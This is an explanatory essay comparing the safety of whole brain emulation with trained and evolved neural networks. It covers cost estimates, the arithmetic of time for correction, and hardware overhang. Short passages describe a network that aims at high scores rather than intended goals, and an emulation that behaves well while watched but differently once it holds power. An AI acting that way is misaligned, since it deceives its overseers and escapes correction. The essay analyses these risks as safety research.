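# The safety of whole brain emulation compared with trained and evolved neural networks

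## Emulated, trained and evolved minds

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making an artificial mind by copying an existing one. Researchers would scan a particular human brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model, which would behave much as the brain's owner would when run. No one has yet emulated a human brain. The AI systems now in use are artificial neural networks, which are webs of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. To train a network, a computer adjusts these strengths until the network does well on some measure. Engineers can also evolve a network by making many random variants and building on those that score best.

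Writers on the dangers of advanced AI have compared these routes for most of two decades. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If an AGI had faulty goals, people would need time to notice and correct them before its influence grew too large to reverse. Some of these writers think copied human minds would allow more time for correction, or require less, because a copy of a decent person starts out with the same decent motives.

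### Copying a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, trace the idea of emulation to 1929, when the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts. They credit Ralph Merkle with the first careful technical analysis, in 1989. Their report, a roadmap that grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, gave the idea its present form. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, a group now aims to publish a revised edition.

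The word "emulation" comes from computer science, and Sandberg and Bostrom use it more strictly than "simulation". A simulation has to match only the outward results of the thing it models, while an emulation reproduces the inner workings that cause them. They put this in symbols. Let $x(t)$ be the state of a brain at time $t$, $I$ its input and $O$ its output:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

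A computer model with state $X$ and rule $F$ simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if $F$ is the same as the brain's rule $f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A chatbot that had learned to imitate someone's letters might pass as a simulation for a while, but it would not be an emulation. Even a good emulation would eventually diverge from the original, since a circuit of only three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's background noise.

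Building an emulation requires a scan of a brain and a functional model. The scan records the brain's neurons, their connections and the strength of those connections. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) describes the usual proposal, in which technicians freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and image the slices with an array of microscopes, and software then traces the connections. The workshop's consensus was that this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The resulting map is static, so to make it run, researchers also need the functional model, which is the set of rules by which neurons respond to input and change over time.

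Anatomists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons in 1986, but in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom reported that nobody had yet measured in detail how those neurons behave electrically. They expected laboratory experiments on neurons, together with mass scanning, to fill such gaps. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, is very doubtful. He points out that neurons compute inside their own branches as well as between one another, that some 200 less common signalling chemicals modulate them, and that slicing a brain destroys the activity researchers would want to observe. He thinks emulation probably needs nanoscale probes inside living brains.

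This dispute rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that details below some level don't matter to behaviour. In an informal poll, most workshop participants put that level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom concede in their roadmap that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

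Neither task requires explaining how neurons produce thought. Sandberg and Bostrom regard this as an advantage, because engineers could copy the parts and let the behaviour emerge. It also means the first people to run an emulation might not understand its reasoning any better than they understand their own.

Unlike emulation, brain-inspired AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any individual's brain, though it draws on much of the same research. Older sources call it neuromorphic AI. Bostrom gives learning from reward and layered perceptual processing as principles already known, and supposes that a few more might be enough to build a working system with little biological realism. Eth says that brain-inspired AI needs more conceptual understanding of the brain than emulation does, but less understanding of its details.

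A simulated human brain that copies no particular person falls between the two. Sandberg and Bostrom list this "species generic" emulation as a separate level of success. It shows the full range of normal human behaviour and can learn as people do. An individual emulation must also resemble the original brain more than any other brain, and keep most of that person's memories and skills. The distinction matters for safety because a generic brain has no past, so nobody could choose it for its record of good conduct or ask people who knew the original person whether it was behaving oddly.

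Eth draws the relation between a design's similarity to the human brain and its safety as a J-shaped curve. Eth argues that safety falls at first because more brain-like designs are messier, and so harder to give the values their builders choose. Safety then rises sharply close to a full copy, because the copy already contains human values. Brain-inspired AI sits at the bottom of the curve. The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on measurements, but it explains why people who favour emulation worry about getting only part of the way to a full copy.

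### Training and evolving a network

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its connection strengths, which in a large network number in the billions. Write the whole list of them as $\theta$. Training begins with a measure of error, $L(\theta)$, such as how badly the network predicts the next word in a text. Calculus gives the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and each training step moves a short way in the opposite direction:

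$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If the goal is to increase a reward instead of reducing an error, the minus sign becomes a plus. The computer repeats this step many times.

Artificial evolution needs no calculus, only scores. The version with the neatest rule goes by the name of evolution strategies, and Gupta (2026), in *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies*, breaks it into three stages. The computer makes $N$ copies of the network and adds random noise $\epsilon_i$, scaled by a small number $\sigma$, to the strengths in each copy. It then gives every copy a reward $r_i$. Finally it adds up the random changes, weighting each by how far its copy scored above or below the average $\bar r$. With $\sigma$ written out, as *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) does, the rule is:

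$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - \bar r)\,\epsilon_i$$

In Gupta's physical analogy, each copy is a particle whose mass is its reward, and with enough copies the network moves towards the swarm's centre of mass.

The two rules are close, and in a toy case they give the same result. Suppose a network has a single connection strength, now at 1, the ideal value is 3, and the error is the squared distance from 3. The gradient at 1 is −4, so with a step size of 0.1 the training rule moves the strength to 1.4. Evolution strategies might instead try the values 1.1 and 0.9. If reward is the negative of the error, these values score −3.61 and −4.41. The second formula then gives a step of 0.4, which also moves the strength to 1.4.

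Evolution matches gradient training less closely when a network has billions of connection strengths, because most of a random change lies in directions that don't affect the score. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) splits each step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. As the number of copies $N$ grows, the part along the gradient keeps its expected size, while the other part, which is noise, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. This kind of evolution is in effect a noisier form of gradient training. Its practical advantage, emphasised in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), is that it also works where the score has no usable gradient.

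Other forms of artificial evolution are less like training. Classical evolution strategies discard all but the best candidates and move to the average of the survivors. Genetic algorithms, the form usually meant in the older safety literature, breed a population of candidates under selection, so the process need not follow any single slope. Findings about evolution strategies may therefore not apply to genetic algorithms.

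### Where the goals come from

An emulation gets its goals from the person scanned. Whatever makes someone kind, ambitious or afraid lies in the structure and working of their brain, so a faithful enough copy has the same motives without anyone having to identify them or write them down. The result depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the copy matches the person's thought, motives and learning. Bostrom accepts that a very good process could preserve all of someone's beliefs, desires and personality, but he thinks a cruder process would probably work first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind".

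The goals of a trained or evolved network are set less directly. Both formulas above contain connection strengths and a score but no term for goals, so any goals the finished network has are a by-product of the scoring. Two networks could earn identical scores on every training task, one because it aims at what its designers wanted and the other because it aims at high scores. Selection by score cannot separate them, and the difference might show only in a situation absent from training. Eth adds a worry specific to genetic algorithms, that mutation and selection could greatly change the candidates' values even if those values were fairly good at the start.

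### How the comparison changed

Early comparisons, from about 2008 to 2014, mostly set emulation against alternatives other than trained and evolved networks. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a choice between developing intelligent algorithms by hand and replicating a human brain. In an article from the same year, Bostrom preferred the mathematical, hand-designed route because it would be more likely to force programmers to understand what they were building. He disliked brute-force search, including genetic algorithms, because it would be less likely to do so.

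Re-running evolution by brute force also looked unaffordable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, cited Bostrom's estimate that re-running the evolution of intelligence would take between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> FLOPS-years. One FLOPS-year is the computation done in a year at one arithmetical operation per second. Christiano estimated that 500 billion dollars would buy about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS-years. Another commenter objected that Bostrom's estimate covered only the simulated neurons and left out the computation needed to test how intelligent each creature was. But Christiano also saw ways in which the total might be far lower. One was gradient training, the method behind modern neural networks, which can be faster than blind variation by a factor as large as the number of connection strengths. For evolution, that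 might mean a speedup of ten orders of magnitude.

Developers later used that trick at enormous scale. The rival to emulation is now a network that first learns to predict human text and is then trained further on rewards. Evolution also plays a small part. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) applies evolution strategies to the reward stage of language models and compares them with GRPO, a gradient method for the same stage. Forecasters have adjusted to this change. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe models that project when AGI will arrive, based partly on the computing power that developers use to train AI systems.

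Trained networks change the older arguments in both directions. Hand-designed AI was supposed to have one clear advantage over a copied brain, which was that its makers would understand it. Trained networks lack that advantage, and Bostrom's complaint about brute force applies to them fairly well. On the other hand, the AI of the older debate would have had no information about human values unless someone managed to specify them, whereas a network trained on human writing learns a great deal about what people value and how they reason. A network can learn about values without adopting them, and training on rewards can change what it learned from the text. Still, the contrast between a human copy and a wholly alien machine is weaker than it was in 2014.

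Whether emulation is safer depends on which failure it should be safe against. A mind may pursue goals that nobody intended. It may also obey owners who use it against everyone else, and a human-like mind is no protection against that. Emulations might themselves suffer. Most of the literature deals with unintended goals, for which the useful measure is room for correction, meaning the number of times people can find and fix a fault before the systems' influence grows too large to reverse.

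A slower route could be safer for humanity but worse for people alive today. Grace's later post *Superintelligence 27*, on another chapter of Bostrom's book, notes that these people may die within the century unless advanced technology saves them, so speed matters more to them than to humanity over the long run.

More capable AI of another kind would probably follow emulation. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, the period in which a new kind of mind goes from first working to dominating the economy or research, but that the total risk is unclear once a second transition follows. The fair comparison is therefore between two whole sequences, and the question is whether a world that reaches emulation first and more advanced AI afterwards would give people more chances to correct unintended goals than a world that goes straight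 to AGI through trained networks.

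## Why slow and costly early emulations might leave time to correct mistakes

A simple ratio expresses room for correction. Let $T$ be the time before the systems' influence grows too large to reverse. One round of correction consists of detecting a fault, diagnosing it and repairing it. The number of rounds that fit in is then

$$R = \frac{T}{t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{repair}}}$$

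If influence must multiply by a factor $K$ to pass the point of no return, and it doubles every $d$ years, then the time available for correction is $T = d \log_2 K$. If $K$ is 1,000, influence must double about ten times. A doubling time of two years then leaves about 20 years, enough for 20 one-year rounds of correction. If influence doubles every month, people have about ten months, which is too short for even one such round. Nobody knows the value of $K$, so the ratio of $T$ to the length of a round is more useful for comparing two routes than for predicting the outcome of either.

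Slow growth in influence always raises $R$, but slow thinking can lower it because faults take longer to appear in a slow mind. If a personality change emerges after a year of experience, it takes a year to appear in an emulation that runs at human speed and about ten weeks in one that runs five times faster.

### The argument from cost

According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom lists a slower transition as one of three possible safety benefits of emulation, though he is unsure it would be slower. Emulations might use computers inefficiently, leaving them less spare computing power to expand into. They might also be faster and more numerous than people but no smarter. Bostrom thinks a slower transition may be easier to control, but he also thinks it makes several rival powers more likely to emerge, which he counts as a drawback.

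The argument from cost has five premises:

1. The first emulations run at about human speed and cost far more than a human worker.
2. Because they cost so much, only a few run at once.
3. Their number grows only as fast as computing gets cheaper.
4. Their faults show while they are still few.
5. Trained networks are different, because one costly training run produces a system whose copies are cheap.

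### What one emulation would cost

The most detailed estimate comes from a 2026 memo on LessWrong, an online forum. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*, an automated summary of the memo, identifies the author only as djbinder. The author worked on the main text with Claude, an AI model, and acknowledges that Claude wrote most of the appendices. The appendices contain the detailed calculations, so the figures need checking.

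Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the model of the brain on which djbinder builds. It divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates how electrically charged atoms flow through the membrane of each. Every synapse, the junction between two neurons, can briefly strengthen or weaken with use. The computer moves the whole model forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the number of operations per second is

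$$(8.6\times10^{10})(3.45\times10^{6}) + (1.7\times10^{14})(8\times10^{4}) \approx 1.4\times10^{19}$$

The second term, for the synapses, makes up 98 percent of the total. An H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI developers use, does about $6.7\times10^{13}$ operations of this kind per second, so the arithmetic alone would require about 209,000 chips. Fetching the data for every synapse at every step would raise that to between 400,000 and a million.

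Most of this work is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire only about one to five times a second, so at more than 99.9 percent of steps nothing happens at a given synapse. Event-driven code updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, and djbinder estimates that this would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster. Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips must hold the state of every synapse, active or not. The memo's estimate is 1 to 3.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one emulation needs roughly 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 as the central estimate. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, running it costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

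The same steps limit the speed, because all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. They have 100 microseconds for each step at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times. With 20,000 chips, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 11 microseconds. That leaves some time for communication at five times human speed and none at ten, so djbinder puts the maximum at about five. Buying four times as many chips could raise this maximum somewhat by cutting the neuron work to about 3 microseconds a step, though the chips would also have more communicating to do.

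Zanichelli and colleagues agree that memory and the links between chips are now the main obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain. They are more hopeful about event-driven code, which they expect to cut the computation by several orders of magnitude even in this scenario. The memo's figure looks sounder, because the neurons account for 2 percent of the work and event-driven code can't skip them, so the saving can't be much more than fiftyfold.

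Other inputs to the memo look too favourable. The low and central estimates assume that engineers can delete the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has shown for a realistic brain simulation. According to one appendix, if the data on long-term learning need full numerical precision, the memory rises to about 4.5 petabytes, which would take about 56,000 chips, more than the top of the published range. The number of synapses is also uncertain. Maximilian Schons's Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer* implies 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron, while a total of 170 trillion works out at about 2,000. With Schons's numbers, the central estimate would be 30,000 to 60,000 chips.

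Even these figures assume the model is detailed enough. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that their scenario leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. It also leaves out long-term learning, so an emulation built this way could not form new memories. The memo allows for learning by doubling the computer memory for each synapse, but that is a guess about mechanisms nobody can yet model well. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations per second for a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the uncertainty will remain until researchers agree on how much detail is enough.

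The largest simulation so far ran much slower than the memo's estimate. In 2024, according to Asimov Press, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of biological time. They guessed at most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a simulation of similar design, with 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster whose theoretical peak was 126 quadrillion operations per second. The memo's central cluster would have a theoretical peak only 10 to 20 times higher, yet djbinder expects it to run a more detailed model up to 600 times faster than the Fudan simulation. Better software would have to provide the rest of that speedup, a factor of at least 30.

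The first premise therefore seems right that early emulations would be costly, if they need roughly this much biological detail. But they may be even slower than it assumes. At 1/120 of natural speed, one day of thought would take four months. Such an emulation would be harmless but nearly impossible to test for slow changes in character.

### How many could run, and how soon

Running one emulation continuously at $40,000 an hour would cost about $350 million a year. A government or a large company could afford a few dozen, and it would need buildings full of chips to run them. Those buildings would make the projects easier to find and inspect. The cost would also keep out small groups, which Bostrom expects to care less about safety.

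Estimates of how long this would last usually ask when an emulation would become as cheap as a person. If an hour of skilled human work costs $200 and the same hour from an emulation costs $40,000, the emulation's cost must fall by a factor of 200. Since $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$, that requires 7.6 halvings, which take about 15 years if prices halve every two years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the performance of AI chips per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year from early 2023 to late 2025. At that rate, the cost of a fixed amount of computing halves every 1.7 years, and the wait is 13 years. Epoch AI's earlier figures put the halving time at 2.07 years for chips used in machine learning and 2.46 years for graphics chips in general.

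The starting cost matters about as much as the rate. An emulation running at five times human speed does five hours of human work in an hour, so if it costs $40,000 an hour to run, each hour of human work costs $8,000. The table covers the memo's full range, from the cheapest emulation at the highest speed to the most expensive at human speed.

| Cost of one hour's work | Multiple of a $200 wage | Halvings needed | Years at 1.7 per halving | Years at 2.07 | Years at 2.46 |
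|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 20 | 4.3 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| $8,000 | 40 | 5.3 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| $40,000 | 200 | 7.6 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| $80,000 | 400 | 8.6 | 15 | 18 | 21 |

All these waits could be underestimates, because emulations need memory more than processing power, and memory has improved more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer of 2004, with El Capitan, an American one of 2024. Processing power rose about 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold, so memory took about 1.7 times as long to double. If the price of memory has fallen more slowly by the same factor, it takes nearly three years to halve, and the central case takes 22 years instead of 13. This is only a rough correction because the two machines had different budgets.

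The estimates could also be too long, because some emulations would be worth running at more than $200 an hour. A scientist whose time is worth $2,000 an hour would be worth emulating once the cost had halved twice from $8,000, which would take about three and a half years. A government might pay well above the market rate for workers who could never leave or talk to a journalist.

The third premise has a larger problem, which is that the number of emulations depends on how much computing their owners buy as well as on its price. The memo relies on a forecast that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, 1 percent of that stock could run 9 emulations at the end of 2025 and 50 at the end of 2027. The number would double about every 10 months, compared with about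 every 20 months from falling prices alone. Owners could also increase it tenfold in a few weeks by raising the emulations' share of the chips from 1 percent to 10 percent.

The premise is false as stated, but the number of emulations would still be limited, since even the entire hardware stock forecast for 2027 could run only about 5,000. A thousandfold increase from the first few would be slow by the standards of software, taking about 17 years if the number grew as fast as hardware prices fall and about 8 years if it grew as fast as the hardware stock.

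### How soon faults would show

Time helps only if people use it to find faults. Some faults would be obvious within minutes. If the functional model were badly wrong about how neurons respond to a signal, the emulation would probably be incoherent or have something like a seizure. The greater concern in the memo is errors in the rules for how synapses change over hours and days. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble someone who had taken a drug for years, still recognisable to friends but different in learning, emotional control and personality. Such a fault could take months to notice if the emulation ran at human speed.

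Fixing mistakes would also be slow. To correct the functional model, researchers might need new experiments on neurons grown in the laboratory, which take one to three months to mature. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the scan had missed something, they would have to scan someone else, which djbinder thinks would take two to four months even with the help of superhuman AI. If one round of correction took a year, which is a reasonable guess, the 8 to 17 years above would allow 8 to 17 rounds.

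Having few emulations makes some faults harder to find. An error in the functional model would affect every copy, so even a handful would reveal it. A rare fault is different. If something happens to an emulation with probability $p$ in a year, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent emulation-years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A population of emulations small enough to be safe can be too small to provide much evidence about safety. If each of 20 emulations had a 1 percent yearly chance of a dangerous breakdown, observers would have only an 18 percent chance of seeing one in the first year. If none occurred that year, the true yearly rate could still be as high as 14 percent per emulation, at the 95 percent confidence level.

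Some faults may not exist until emulations have power. A copy in a laboratory, watched by a dozen engineers, has little to gain by disobeying them. The same copy might act differently at the head of a ministry staffed by other copies of itself, just as plenty of biological people have behaved well until they gained authority over others. The small number of early emulations gives no protection against such a fault, because the fault appears only after emulations have stopped being marginal. Suppose again that influence becomes irreversible after growing a thousandfold, and that the fault first shows after it has grown 500-fold. Only one doubling remains, which takes 1.7 years at the pace of falling prices or ten months at the pace of the growing stock, leaving time for at most one round of correction.

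The fourth premise is therefore reasonable for copying errors but weak for faults of character that depend on circumstances. These faults matter more than copying errors if emulations are to do important work, because the case for emulations rests on their character.

### Why trained networks are different

Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Developers who finish a training run therefore already have enough chips to run many copies. By the memo's estimate, one running copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) uses 8 to 16 H100 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues describe Colossus, a cluster built by the AI company xAI, as having about 100,000 H100s. At that size, it could run between 6,250 and 12,500 copies of such a model, but only about five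 emulations.

This contrast comes from the cost of running each copy, which is about 1,250 to 2,500 times higher for an emulation than for a network. If later networks need 100 chips each, the ratio falls to 200. People sometimes attribute the contrast to networks being expensive to make and cheap to copy, but the same is true of emulations. A team would spend billions of dollars on the first scan and functional model, and could then duplicate the resulting file as easily as any other data of its size.

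$R$ depends on how long each round of correction takes as well as on the speed of spread, so a faster spread doesn't by itself leave less room for correction. With thousands of copies at work, developers of a trained network can collect evidence of rare faults in days, then change the network and test it again without growing neurons. If each round took two weeks, they could fit 17 rounds into eight months. Emulations with year-long rounds would need 17 years. The argument from cost favours emulation only if fixing a trained network takes about as long as fixing an emulation, or if developers often think they have fixed a fault when they haven't.

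### Sudden falls in cost

Better programs could cut the cost of an emulation much faster than improvements in chips, the only source of savings considered so far. In the memo's estimates, event-driven code, shorter numbers and the deletion of weak synapses together reduce the requirement from at least 400,000 chips to at most 40,000. At Epoch AI's recent rate, chip prices would take more than five years to fall tenfold. The memo assumes that engineers have this code from the start, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the common simulation programs mostly lack the tools for it. The first emulation might therefore run on wasteful code and become ten times cheaper soon afterwards. The same budget could then run ten times as many emulations, perhaps within weeks.

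Distillation, which here means training a smaller network to reproduce what the emulation does, could cut the cost further. Carlsmith's central estimate, as djbinder reports it, is that $10^{15}$ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. A single H100 can perform about that many of the matrix calculations that neural networks use. Nobody knows how to build a distilled emulation that efficient, but it would cost about $2 an hour instead of $40,000, a reduction equivalent to about 24 years of falling prices. The estimate covers only arithmetic, and Open Philanthropy notes that computers also need memory and the means to move data quickly.

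How well distillation would work depends on what the smaller network learns from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could train a replacement for each region on the signals passing in and out of it, which an emulation produces in enormous quantities. If they had only the emulation's words and actions, they would get far less information per hour. According to the memo, engineers could probably distil the next few seconds of a person's behaviour at a tolerable cost, but might not be able to do the same for how the person's beliefs change over years. Recording ten years of an emulation's life at five times human speed would take two years and cost about $700 million. It would also mean putting a person through ten years of experience to generate training data, which raises a moral objection.

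The price of $700 million would not deter a company that expected to sell the result millions of times. But the company would be selling a network trained to match the emulation's outputs. That network would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and it might share the emulated person's manner without the motives behind it. Its copies would also be cheap enough to spread like those of any other trained network.

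## When the first emulations would be fast and numerous instead

The estimate of $40,000 an hour is for an emulation running on the computers of 2026. Nobody can run one on them, because nobody has scanned a whole human brain or worked out a functional model to go with the scan. By the time both exist, computing will probably be much cheaper. Suppose emulation first works in 2045 and the price of computing halves every two years until then. The cost of an hour, in dollars, will be

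$$\frac{40{,}000}{2^{19/2}} \approx 55$$

The emulation would undercut human workers from its first day. At five times human speed, an hour's worth of its work would cost $11, while a skilled worker costs about $200 an hour. The price would have fallen below $200 around 2041, four years before anyone had an emulation to sell, so the 15 years in which emulations were supposed to stay rare and expensive would already have ended when the first one ran.

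The $350 million a year that would run one emulation in 2026 would run about 720 in 2045. Writers on AI call this spare capacity a hardware overhang, meaning the computing power already on hand when a new kind of mind first works. An overhang uses up time for correction in advance. Take the earlier formula for the time available, $T = d \log_2 K$, and count the growth in influence from a single expensive emulation. If a project can run $H$ emulations as soon as it can run any, the time left is

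$$T = d \log_2 \frac{K}{H}$$

If $K$ is 1,000 and the doubling time is two years, starting with 720 emulations instead of one cuts the time from about 20 years to less than a year.

### Computing, scanning or the functional model

The idea of an overhang first came up in arguments about AI. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examine a popular forecast that cheap computers would outperform the brain within a few decades, that software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades, and that such AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. They doubt that the software would follow so readily. In a blog post on their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg points out that since 1970 computing power had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically.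 He suggests that progress depends on rare ideas and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't replace 1,000 working for ten.

The transition would go very differently depending on whether the obstacle is computing power or ideas. If it is computing power, the first human-level AI will need about as much as its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies, so growth will have to wait for more hardware. If it is ideas, hardware will keep improving long after it is good enough, and whoever has the missing idea will be able to run many copies at once. Sandberg concludes that a late but smooth transition is hard to argue for coherently.

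He also says the argument applies to emulation, where the functional model takes the place of software. At the time he saw emulation as a possible way to avoid a late and sudden arrival of AI, since people could speed it up by working harder on scanning and neuroscience. But if neuroscience stalled, chips would keep improving, and emulation would arrive with the same overhang.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tries to put numbers on this. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times over and counts the outcomes. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs produces three dates. For computing, the model draws the level of biological detail an emulation needs, a project budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a projection of computing prices, and then finds the year in which the budget first buys enough power for one emulation at human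 speed. For scanning, it assumes that serious research starts at some point in the next 30 years and takes about a decade, give or take a decade. The functional model has the same starting date but a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives when all the parts are ready:

$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max(T_{\text{computing}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{model}})$$

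If, for example, scanning were ready in 2038, computing in 2050 and the functional model in 2062, emulation would arrive in 2062. Chips would by then have improved for 12 years beyond what one emulation needs. If the price of computing halved every two years, a budget that could have paid for running one emulation in 2050 would pay for running 64 in 2062.

In 20 percent of the runs, emulation never arrives because computing power levels off too soon. In the others, the median arrival date is 2064, and the middle half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Computing power is the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of cases, the functional model in 35 percent, and scanning in 8 percent.

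The order in which computing, scanning and the functional model become ready also affects how much warning people get. If computing comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and anyone following the field will know that human emulation needs only more powerful computers. If the functional model comes last, the breakthrough may come long after most people have stopped paying attention to the field. If scanning comes last, Sandberg expects that a few scanned brains might serve as templates for many emulations.

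### How many emulations a million dollars would buy

Sandberg measures the overhang by "overshoot", the number of emulations that a million dollars can run when emulation arrives. He chose a million dollars because an emulation starts to compete with human workers at about that price. In runs where computing comes last, the project can only just afford one emulation, so overshoot must lie between 0.001, for a budget of $1 billion, and 1, for a budget of $1 million.

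When scanning or the functional model comes last, nothing in Sandberg's model limits overshoot. It stays below 1,000 in the densest half of the runs, but reaches several billion in the top quarter and $10^{16}$ in the top tenth. Overshoot cannot exceed 1 when computing comes last, so the top quarter must come entirely from the 43 percent of runs in which scanning or the functional model does. If Sandberg's percentiles cover all the runs in which emulation arrives, as they seem to, more than half of that 43 percent begin with billions of emulations for every million dollars.

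Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible the extreme cases are, and the energy they would require is a reason to doubt them. His median projection for 2100 is that one dollar will buy $7.7\times10^{26}$ instructions per second. Erasing a bit of information at room temperature takes at least $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules (the Landauer limit). If each instruction erased just one bit, a computer costing one dollar would draw about two megawatts. Computers that never erase information could in principle avoid the limit, but nobody has built a practical one, and the model leaves out the cost of energy. The billions therefore come mostly from extending a price curve further than it can probably go.

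The argument from cost would fail even with a much smaller overshoot. At $55 an hour, a million dollars would run two emulations for a year. That overshoot is tiny by the standards of Sandberg's model, yet emulations would still be cheaper than skilled people from the start.

Sandberg describes the inputs as his own guesses, and the results shift a good deal when he changes the assumption about computing.

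| Assumed growth in computing | Median arrival | What arrives last | Emulations per $1 million on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off eventually (main data) | 2064 | Computing 56%, functional model 35%, scanning 8% | Under 1,000 in the densest half of runs, with an enormous tail |
| Levels off eventually (older data) | 2059 | Functional model 51%, computing 32%, scanning 17% | Similar in the densest half, with a smaller tail |
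| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | Usually computing | Generally few |

With the older data, emulation never arrives in 51 percent of runs. The steady exponential gives the latest dates because it follows the long-run trend and leaves out a speed-up after 2000. It also gives the most gradual arrivals, because slow chips make computing power the last requirement to be met.

More recent estimates suggest that computing won't be the last requirement to be met. The $350 million a year implied by djbinder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), is well within the range of budgets that Sandberg considered. If the memo is right about how much detail an emulation needs, the richest projects could already afford the chips. According to djbinder, neither the scanning methods nor the functional models are close to ready. If so, the overhang will grow each year until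 they are.

### Slower chips and more detailed brains

Progress in hardware may slow down. If the price of computing halves only every four years, an emulation that first works in 2045 will cost about $1,500 an hour. Its cost would have to fall more than sevenfold to match a skilled worker's, which would take another 11 or 12 years. Memory could also delay cheap emulations, since an emulation needs so much of it. If memory prices set the cost and halve every 2.9 years, an emulation will cost about $420 an hour in 2045 and reach $200 around 2048. The result is just as sensitive to faster progress. If prices halve every 1.7 years, Epoch AI's recent rate, an emulation will cost only $17 an hour in 2045.

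An emulation may also need more biological detail than the memo assumes. If it needed a thousand times as much computing, it would cost about $55,000 an hour in 2045 and wouldn't fall to $200 an hour until about 2061. Early emulations would then be as slow and expensive as the original argument requires. Sandberg finds that emulation is unlikely to be feasible at all if the model has to track the cell's proteins.

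Whether the first emulations would be fast and numerous depends heavily on whether the extra detail has to be in the running emulation or only in the research that leads to it. djbinder thinks that the rules by which synapses change over hours and days depend on molecular machinery such as gene expression and protein synthesis. Researchers could learn these rules by stimulating neurons in the laboratory and then examining their molecules, or by simulating small pieces of synapse molecule by molecule, though simulation would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. They might then be able to compress the rules into a few equations for each synapse. In that case, the molecular detail would delay the functional model without increasing the computing needed to run emulations, so the overhang would be larger. If the rules could not be compressed, every emulation would have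 to include the molecular detail, and computing power would probably be the last requirement met after all.

The brain may be more complicated than we think, but this is a reason to expect slow and costly emulations only if the complications can't be simplified away. Nobody yet knows whether they can be.

### Why usefulness could jump

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks sudden, very large advances are more likely with AI than with emulation. Grace is less sure that a transition led by emulation would be slower, and says there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress with emulation. The reason is probably that an emulation is worth very little until it works properly.

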